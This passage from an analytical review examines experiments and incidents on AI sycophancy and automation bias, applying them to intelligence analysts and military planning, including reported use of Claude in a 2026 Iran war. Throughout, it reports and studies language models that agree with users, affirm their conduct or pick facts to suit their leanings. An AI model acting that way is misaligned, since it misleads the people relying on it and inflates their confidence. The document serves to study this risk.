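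The confidence results fit Batista and Griffiths' theory better than the discovery rates do. In the most direct test, the discovery rate was 8.4 percent with sequences chosen to fit the guess and 14.1 percent with sequences chosen to contradict it, a difference that could be due to chance. The large gap between the default model and random sequences is much clearer, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

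The experiment had no group without an AI, so it does not show that the default model made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. In Wason's original version, people chose their own sequences to test, and overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess, so someone working alone might do no better than the default model's users. The random list is a demanding standard because its sequences follow the true rule whether or not they fit the guess, and an analyst working alone rarely has a source like that.

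It is also unclear how much of the default model's effect was sycophancy. After 2-4-6, a sequence like 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation whatever the participant has guessed. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the model may have treated a request for help as a request for verification, or continued the conversation in a consistent way. They could test this by giving the model different guesses and checking whether its sequences changed to match. The model that praised people did not lead to fewer discoveries than the default one, which suggests the choice of examples mattered more than the tone.

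More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the group whose sequences fitted the guess. If the missing people in the random group had kept their original confidence, the average fall would have been about 48 points instead of 57. Drop-out is also unlikely to explain the difference in discovery. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, about 24 percent of the whole group would have found the rule, four times the rate with the default model.

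### Political attitudes and personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

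Conlon and Schwardmann write that these experiments found no effect of standard models, and that explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable models only sometimes shifted attitudes. The abstract by Rathje and colleagues reports effects only for sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, and it does not qualify them with "sometimes". The experiments are therefore good evidence about those chatbots, but the claim about standard models, which the abstract neither confirms nor contradicts, rests on Conlon and Schwardmann's account.

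Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in March 2026 as an expanded version of their earlier work. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot. The researchers steered them toward relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress.

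People who got affirming replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.5 in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming reply.

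Telling readers that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. A warm, humanlike style made no difference to their judgment either. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may be why they made people less willing to make amends. An analyst faces a similar risk if a model's answer doesn't mention how the other government sees the troop movements.

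### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, groups with opposite initial leanings ended up about as far apart after using the more sycophantic chatbot as they did without a chat. But the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the sycophantic chatbot than with the standard one. Without the no-chat group, the researchers would have reported that sycophancy pushes people apart.

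| Experiment | Advice | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Standard chatbot | No chat | Choices | 0.22 closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot | No chat | Choices | No clear change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot | Standard chatbot | Choices | 0.18 further apart |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot | No chat | Confidence in the leaning | 0.12 further apart |
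| Batista and Griffiths | Default model's examples | Random examples | Finding the rule | 5.9% against 29.5% |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot | Disagreeable chatbot | Political attitudes | More extreme and certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming chatbot | Disapproving chatbot | Belief in being right | 1.0 point higher |

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group, as they acknowledge, so the difference they found could come from affirmation, disapproval or both. They also found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A group that gets no reply would avoid that problem.

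Their affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was also fairly typical. When they sent its opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Roughly three-quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to boost confidence. Both teams therefore tested a roughly ordinary level of sycophancy, which one compared with silence and the other with criticism.

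The studies' different outcome measures explain more of the disagreement. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes and certainty, and Cheng and colleagues measured conviction and intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns choices, many of which affected participants' pay. Their more sycophantic chatbot did make participants' confidence diverge, as the other teams' findings would suggest. A person can become surer of a view without acting on it differently, at least for a while.

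The experiments also differ in where the evidence came from. Batista and Griffiths' participants depended on the model for every new sequence, so its choice of examples determined what they could learn. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had the full task description, and the chatbot added arguments and calculations. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the chatbot had only one person's account. An analyst who asks a model to find relevant reports is more like Batista and Griffiths' participants, because the model's selection determines what the analyst sees. An analyst who has read all the reports and wants a second opinion is more like Conlon and Schwardmann's participants.

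In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, one-sided facts made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann reached the same conclusion about which part of sycophancy moves opinions. A model that stops complimenting users but still selects facts to suit them would probably remain just as misleading.

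The subject itself may also have an effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake. Their moral tasks showed the least convergence, though the difference from the other tasks could be due to chance. An official who has publicly argued for a policy for years may respond more like someone defending their conduct in a quarrel than like someone estimating a tax bill.

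### Whether users prefer sycophantic models

If users prefer models that agree with them, developers have a reason to make models more sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred and chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than disapproving ones and were 13 percent more willing to return to the affirming chatbot.

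Conlon and Schwardmann instead found a slight preference for the standard chatbot over the more sycophantic one. On five-point scales, people rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference that could be due to chance. A small share of these choices took effect, so participants had some reason to answer honestly.

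Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of agreement. They would then prefer an ordinary chatbot both to one that criticises them and to one that supports everything they say. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the level of agreement users like best. Consistent with this, they found no trend toward more sycophancy among models released since 2024. If they are right, developers would have little reason to increase or reduce sycophancy.

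How much sycophancy users prefer may depend on what they want from the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann paid participants for good decisions in many of their tasks, whereas people discussing a quarrel may want reassurance. Participants were less keen to consult the chatbot on strategic and moral tasks, and keener on tasks with a correct answer. An analyst whose forecast will be scored has more reason to want criticism than one who mainly wants to get a draft past a superior.

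### An expert who returns to the same question

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment formed their leanings within minutes of reading the problems. An analyst with ten years' experience has a firmer prior. In the researchers' model, people with firmer priors give advice less weight, so the analyst would converge less but also be harder for a sycophantic language model to mislead.

Convergence could even harm such a person. A novice's first impression of a tax problem contains little that a chatbot lacks, but an expert's leaning may reflect knowledge missing from the prompt. If an expert who is right and a novice who is wrong both move toward the model's answer, the novice improves and the expert gets worse. The convergence figure would be the same if the expert improved and the novice got worse.

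Experts would also write different prompts. Instead of sending a ready-made message with a one-line leaning, the analyst might give the model three pages of argument for an imminent attack. The model would have more material to support that view and, unless it searched for other sources, little evidence against it. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models does not cover this case because it used only the first reply to a short message.

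Returning to the same question day after day also allows time for the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated to develop, especially if the user brings a bolder version of the idea each time, as United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbots' effect did not change noticeably over ten tasks, but each task was a new question, so no spiral could build from one to the next.

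Repetition could also help, since an analyst who sees a model endorse two incompatible forecasts in one week may start to discount its agreement. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could follow analysts who work on one question for several weeks, randomly assign some to use a standard model, and record everyone's probabilities before and after each session. They would need to include analysts who lean in both directions and questions that resolve by the end to measure accuracy as well as convergence.

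## Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance in security tasks

The chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had information about which way each user was leaning. An older line of research covers aids that lack this information, such as warning systems and identification software, and tests whether people follow them more or less than their accuracy warrants.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that can result from relying too much on an aid. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the aid gave no warning. Suppose the analyst has software that scans satellite images of the border. The analyst would make an error of commission by withdrawing a warning because the software labeled an invasion force as an exercise, and an error of omission by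 never looking at the images because the software did not detect the trains.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants using software that checks prescriptions acted on incorrect alerts and overlooked mistakes the software had not flagged. But correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would have lost that benefit.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A likely reason is that a long run of right answers makes checking seem pointless.

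A more accurate aid can still be the better one even if its users accept a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose one aid is wrong 2 times in 100 and its user accepts 80 percent of its mistakes, while another is wrong 20 times in 100 and its user accepts 30 percent. Per 100 cases, the first user makes 1.6 errors because of bad advice and the second makes 6. But the first user catches only one mistake in five, which is dangerous if the aid's rare mistakes include the one real attack.

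Lyell and Coiera found automation bias mostly in tasks that involve diagnosing a situation and in tasks where the aid's answer is hard to check, and strategic judgment has both features. They also link the bias to mental workload, although neither complex tasks nor interruptions made a difference in the prescribing experiment. Few of the studies they reviewed included a control condition, so people might have made some of the errors without an aid.

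### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes both accidents in *Patriot Wars*.

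The system mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile, and the crew let it fire. In Hawley's view, the crew did what the Army had trained them to do, at a time when many people overestimated the system's reliability.

The F-18 accident also involved a misunderstanding. After the Tornado shootdown, units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could recheck the target before Patriot fired. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them and either not knowing or forgetting that the order would cause a launch. The units were in automatic mode, and one fired at once. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18.

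Hawley warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. He doubts that a human supervisor adds much safety, because people are poor at staying alert for hours while nothing happens and then stepping in within seconds.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis air defence system, which it uses as an example of bias against the machine. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but that the crew rejected the identification.

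The official record does not support that account. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a statement by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was the crew's job.

Aegis had accurate data. Its recordings show the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a code that any aircraft can use. But crew members reported a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and later a descent toward the ship. An operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airport the airliner had just left, and it probably picked up the military code from a military aircraft on the ground there.

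The investigators suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" caused some of these errors. After the plane was reported as an F-14, one officer appears to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that report. In the Navy history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) instead attributes the reported descent to a reassigned tracking number. The captain used the number to ask about the plane, but the computer had since reassigned it to a US Navy jet that was descending. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the plane. The investigators concluded that a captain who had relied only on the system's data might not have fired.

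Cox also describes the opposite error by the commander of a nearby frigate, who put too much faith in the equipment whose readings the Vincennes crew had overlooked. The commander judged that the plane was an airliner, but did not pass this on because the Vincennes had superior radar and, the commander assumed, a better picture.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Accident reports cover only cases where something went wrong. To measure how often people follow good and bad advice, researchers need a task in which they control the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave such a task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

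Participants saw a picture of a military aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most test rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or switch their answer. The adviser was supposedly either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. In reality the researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

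Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining familiarity (such as following AI news), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table shows the estimated chance that people switched their answer after advice from the AI.

| Type of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
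| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as algorithm aversion among people with the least background, automation bias among those with a modest amount, and more appropriate reliance among those with the most. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

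But people also switch when they drop a wrong answer for a right recommendation, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Participants were close to guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, where chance would give 2.5. A guesser has good reason to follow any adviser who seems better than chance. Random advice contradicts a guesser about half the time, so a switching rate of 25 percent means that people gave way in roughly half of disagreements, assuming they never abandoned an answer the adviser had endorsed. Given what participants had been told about the adviser, even the people at the peak may have relied on it too little.

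The share of switches that improved the answer is a better sign of appropriate reliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50 percent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. The more experienced participants were therefore probably better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to switch.

The adviser's label also affected how often people switched. They switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was said to have completed its testing, but more often for the AI when the adviser was said to be still in testing.

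### Cadets and the general public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The paper reports several rates that look alike but use different denominators.

| What people did | Public | Cadets | Share of which rounds |
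|---|---|---|---|
| Switched answer (summary tables) | 23% | 14% | All rounds with advice from an AI or a human |
| Switched answer (main text) | 11.6% | 6.5% | Not stated |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

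The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate how often people gave in to wrong advice, because about half the rounds counted had right advice. The adjusted figures cover only rounds with wrong advice and control for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds because participants could check the advice in those rounds against a guide. The harder rounds hid one of the features completely.

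They conclude from the last row that cadets and the public were equally averse to the algorithm, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figures only weakly support either claim. Only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so the aversion rate could not be much above 50 percent even if nobody switched. The count also seems to include people who had already given the right answer, which would treat agreement with the algorithm as aversion.

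In both groups, people switched to the right answer in only about one in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The cadets' practice scores suggest that fewer of them had a wrong answer to correct. If so, those who did may have accepted correction more readily than the public, a difference in aversion that the published comparison would not show.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove this. Another possible explanation is that cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public.

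Suppose a cadet and a member of the public both believe that the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and it contradicts them both. The cadet starts with odds of 77 to 23 of being right. The AI's disagreement divides those odds by 70/30, or 2.33, which leaves the cadet 59 percent likely to be right. The same calculation leaves the member of the public 32 percent likely to be right. The cadet should therefore keep their answer and the member of the public should switch, even though they trust the AI equally.

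The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. But they accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher AI background scores. The study also compares American cadets with young people from nine countries.

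If AI education were the cause, we might expect people with more AI background to follow wrong advice less. In the adjusted comparison, background made no significant difference. This does not settle the question, because the adjustment assumed a straight-line relationship and could miss a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly completed its testing (8.5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent), while the description made almost no difference to the public. The main text, where these figures appear, leaves their denominator unclear. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The cadets used the description reasonably, but it could not have made them more accurate, because the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right than the untested one.

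The test measures only errors of commission. Participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of advice made them less careful.

### When the adviser knows the user's view

The advisers in these tests did not know the participants' answers, so they could not adjust their advice to agree with them. A sycophantic language model contradicts its user less often, which can make automation bias look rarer.

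Suppose an analyst judges 200 past border crises and is right about 120. An independent aid is right 80 percent of the time, regardless of the analyst's judgment, and the analyst adopts its answer in half of the cases where they disagree. A sycophantic model would be just as accurate on its own, but it gives its own answer in only a quarter of the cases where it differs from the analyst's, and otherwise endorses the analyst's answer.

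| Out of 200 cases | Independent aid | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a right answer | 24 | 6 |
| Contradicts a wrong answer | 64 | 16 |
| Analyst switches to a wrong answer | 12 | 3 |
| Analyst switches to a right answer | 32 | 8 |
| Final answers that are right | 140 | 125 |

The sycophantic model leaves the analyst with 15 fewer right answers, but a researcher who counted only switches to wrong answers would find a quarter as much automation bias with it.

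When the model agrees with the analyst, no change of answer is recorded, but the agreement can still affect the analyst's confidence. The analyst is right 86 percent of the time when the independent aid agrees (96 cases out of 112), but only 64 percent of the time when the sycophantic model agrees (114 out of 178), barely above the 60 percent they would achieve alone. An analyst who is 86 percent confident after either one agrees will therefore be 22 points too confident in the answers that the sycophantic model endorses. To detect this, experimenters have to record people's confidence before and after the advice, including when the advice agrees with them.

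The Vincennes incident shows why it matters that a source of information is independent of the crew's beliefs. Aegis kept recording that the aircraft was climbing, regardless of what the crew believed. If an officer had told a sycophantic language model that an F-14 was attacking and asked it to interpret the same data, it might have explained the climb as a fighter's manoeuvre. The crew would then have had what looked like a second opinion in favour of firing.

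Some of the findings probably apply to conversations with a language model. People who are unsure of their own judgment have good reason to rely more on any adviser, and a model that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check its answers. The switching rates are less likely to apply, because an analyst usually has more than ten seconds, can ask the model to justify its answer, and has no guide that shows what an invasion looks like.

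### Professionals who use language models

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model was wrong. Experts who can question an adviser are therefore not reliably protected from its mistakes.

In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), Ong and colleagues measured clinicians' confidence as well as their answers on difficult eye cases, with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they abandoned a right answer or kept a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases, and their calibration got worse overall.

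A fluent explanation or a second look at the case, rather than sycophancy, could have raised the clinicians' confidence. Experimenters could separate these causes by hiding the clinician's first answer from the model in half the cases. If confidence in wrong answers rose less when the model had not seen them, sycophancy would be the more likely cause.

Unjustified confidence may last longer in an analyst than in a doctor, because the analyst gets slower feedback, which can be ambiguous. When no attack follows a warning, the warning may have been wrong or may have prevented the attack.

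Average results can hide the cases that matter most. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of how people perform when an AI does a task well, moderately or badly. Experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them, and the AI made people perform either slightly better or much worse. Suppose a model raises an analyst's accuracy by 2 percentage points in 95 percent of cases and lowers it by 30 points in the rest. An agency that looked only at the average gain of 0.4 points would approve the model, even if the bad cases were mostly surprise attacks and the model therefore made the agency's warnings worse.

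## Evidence from forecasting platforms, governments and armed forces

An agency worried about one model's blind spots could put each question to models from three companies and average the answers. Spiro tested whether such models make different mistakes in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), giving GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each question came with some background text, and each model replied with a single probability. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

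The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect relationship. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. No prompt contained a user's opinion, so sycophancy cannot explain these correlated errors.

### Why averaging the models helps little

If several models have equally variable errors and every pair has the same correlation, then

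variance of the average error = variance of one model's error × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

where k is the number of models and r is the correlation. Averaging three models with unrelated errors would cut the variance by two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.77, the multiplier is (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3, or 0.85, so the variance falls by only 15 percent. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models.

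Averaging also leaves a tilt toward "yes" of about 11 points. Spiro's figures imply that the three models' average forecast would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, slightly better than Claude, the best single model, at 0.161, but far worse than the Metaculus crowd at 0.084. The crowd could follow the news, while the models had only the background text.

The correlation overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because all errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of all questions resolve yes, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for individual people, but takes that range from earlier research, so the comparison is fair only if that research used similar yes-or-no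 questions. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions because all three models had been right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78, almost unchanged.

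The tilt toward "yes" could be a tendency to expect dramatic events or a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. Either would give an analyst who asks "Will they attack?" too high a number. A tendency to agree would also raise the number for "Will the border stay quiet?", and the two answers would add up to more than 100 percent. Spiro's main analysis used one standard prompt and did not reverse the questions.

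Both tendencies would push everyone in an office in the same direction, even if each analyst preferred a different model. The biased assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment may have pushed its users in the same direction.

### Whether forecasters followed the models

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced the Metaculus crowd. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and 179 questions were open both before and after that date. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

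The crowd did tend to move toward the answers that the three models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both move toward the truth as evidence arrives, without either copying the other. Spiro therefore separated the two kinds of movement:

change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The last coefficient measures how much the crowd moved toward the models' forecasts. If the models were 40 points above the crowd, the crowd would have risen by about 1 extra point. The estimate is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, or from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3 in this example.

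This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. If the true pull were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23 percent of the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and had little reason to follow models less accurate than they were. The crowd's forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few people copying a chatbot would barely change it.

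The timing is a bigger problem. The "after" forecasts date from about two months after the launch, when few people routinely used a chatbot. Those who did were using the ChatGPT of early 2023, whereas Spiro measured the pull with later models. If the early ChatGPT gave different answers, the analysis tested for movement toward the wrong numbers. It also provides little evidence about forecasters in late 2026, who can consult systems about as accurate as the Metaculus professionals.

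In a third test, Spiro compared the biases of models and people across five topics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd overestimated the probability of "yes" most on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The clearest case was technology, where both were about 25 points too high. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, a model could reinforce an analyst's error without any sycophancy, because both had learned the same assumptions.

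Five topics are too few to establish this. The shared outcomes are a problem here too, because an unexpected run of "no" results on technology questions would make both the crowd and the models look too optimistic. The correlation was −0.28 on the questions that resolved after the launch, but there were only 60, and the change could easily be due to chance.

### What is known about military use

Armed forces disclose little about how they use language models. Much of what has come out concerns systems that help choose targets in a war leaders have already decided to fight, rather than strategic advice about whether to fight and how the other side will respond.

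The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US forces relied on it to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven's main functions predate language models. Claude seems to be an addition that links the other components and makes them easier to operate. It does not recommend targets directly.

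On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Defense One reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to an adjacent military base, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the fence that later separated the two. Outdated data would mislead planners whatever they believed, so the strike is not evidence of sycophancy.

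*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says the details are not public. The Center's analysts think Central Command probably used Claude through a Palantir tool that lets staff ask questions about operational data in ordinary language. They also say US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

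Armed forces also use AI for exercises. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes American training tools that quickly generate many versions of a scenario. Exercises can shape what officers expect from an opponent, so a slant in the scenarios could affect later judgments even if nobody consulted a model during a crisis.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cooper did not say which decisions he meant or how anyone had judged that they were smarter. Public accounts show that military staff used a language model for some kinds of analysis, but they do not include the staff's questions or the model's answers.

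### Warnings from officials

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports concerns that several officials voiced in March 2026. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's command for transformation, said that AI users must remain able to criticise its output, so that they are not "fooled by a sort of false presentation of things". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried that the military could come to depend on one untrustworthy tool, perhaps one that a rogue developer had tampered with. An unnamed former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the models may have left nothing in place to monitor their effects on users.

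Vandier described over-reliance, and Michael described dependence and sabotage. Neither discussed models that agree with their users. Defense One quotes Batista and Griffiths on sycophancy, but their participants were guessing a number rule, not assessing a threat.

In June 2026, China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). It warned that models would reinforce prejudices and endorse choices commanders had already made, by distorting assessments and leaving out alternatives.

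Liu's account of the article mentions no incident, test or error rate. *PLA Daily* may have been reacting to problems inside the Chinese armed forces, but its explanation, training on human feedback, has been in published research since 2023. The warnings show that officials in rival armed forces take the risk seriously, but not how often it occurs.

### The claim about the Iran war

Some commentators go further and blame sycophantic AI for the American decision to attack Iran. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The government survived under Khamenei's son, and Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor reports that the conflict was still unresolved in late November.

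The earliest detailed version of the claim appears to be in Omar's *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, published on the website House of Saud about three weeks into the war. Omar opens by asserting that AI simulations had "projected rapid regime collapse" and that AI logistics models had predicted control of the strait within 12 hours.

The claim then spread. Dawn's opinion column *Costly reliance* (4 April 2026) attributed similar predictions to AI models and blamed sycophancy for them, citing only unnamed "news reports". Vadrot, a newsletter writer, retold Omar's article while preparing French and Spanish translations. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* repeats the argument without naming the analysis behind it, and sets aside "the specific details of how AI was used". Articles that share an origin count as one piece of evidence, as did several agents' reports of a single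 event in the CIA's replay of the Cuban case.

The claim also appears in a military journal. In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, states as fact that AI tools used in planning the war favoured scenarios of limited escalation because these suited commanders. He writes that the tools did generate worse scenarios, but labelled them "Low Confidence" and left them in annexes. Srivatsan's only cited source for that passage is a Cato Institute post, *A Strategic Failure in Iran*.

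Omar's account goes well beyond what the press reported about Claude. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Central Command used the model to simulate battles, which could mean estimating how long air defences would last. That is different from predicting whether a government would collapse, and nobody has published a simulation that did so. Even an optimistic forecast would not prove sycophancy, and Omar's account also requires that the forecast reached decision-makers and influenced them.

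*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by Marcus, a critic of generative AI, lists sycophancy as one of three reasons to distrust the technology on strategy. Marcus reasonably presents the risk to senior defence officials as a hypothesis, writing that it is "not altogether difficult to imagine" them succumbing to sycophancy.

### The warnings that did not prevail

The fullest account of the decision, the Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), attributes the failed predictions to people. This reconstruction, based on reporting for a book, describes a briefing that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave President Trump in the White House on 11 February. American intelligence officials assessed Netanyahu's case overnight and judged that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military were achievable, but that a popular uprising and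 a change of government were not realistic.

The table takes the four predictions that the columnist in Dawn attributed to AI models, and shows where The Irish Times places them.

| Prediction | Human source | Warning given before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's government would fall | Netanyahu's briefing | CIA director John Ratcliffe called the idea "farcical" |
| Iranians would rise up | The same briefing, citing Israeli intelligence | US intelligence officials considered it detached from reality |
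| The Strait of Hormuz would stay open | The same briefing, and Trump's assumption that Iran would give in first | General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, warned that Iran might block it |
| The war would be short | Trump, encouraged by Iran's weak response to US bombing in June 2025 | Vice President JD Vance warned of regional chaos |

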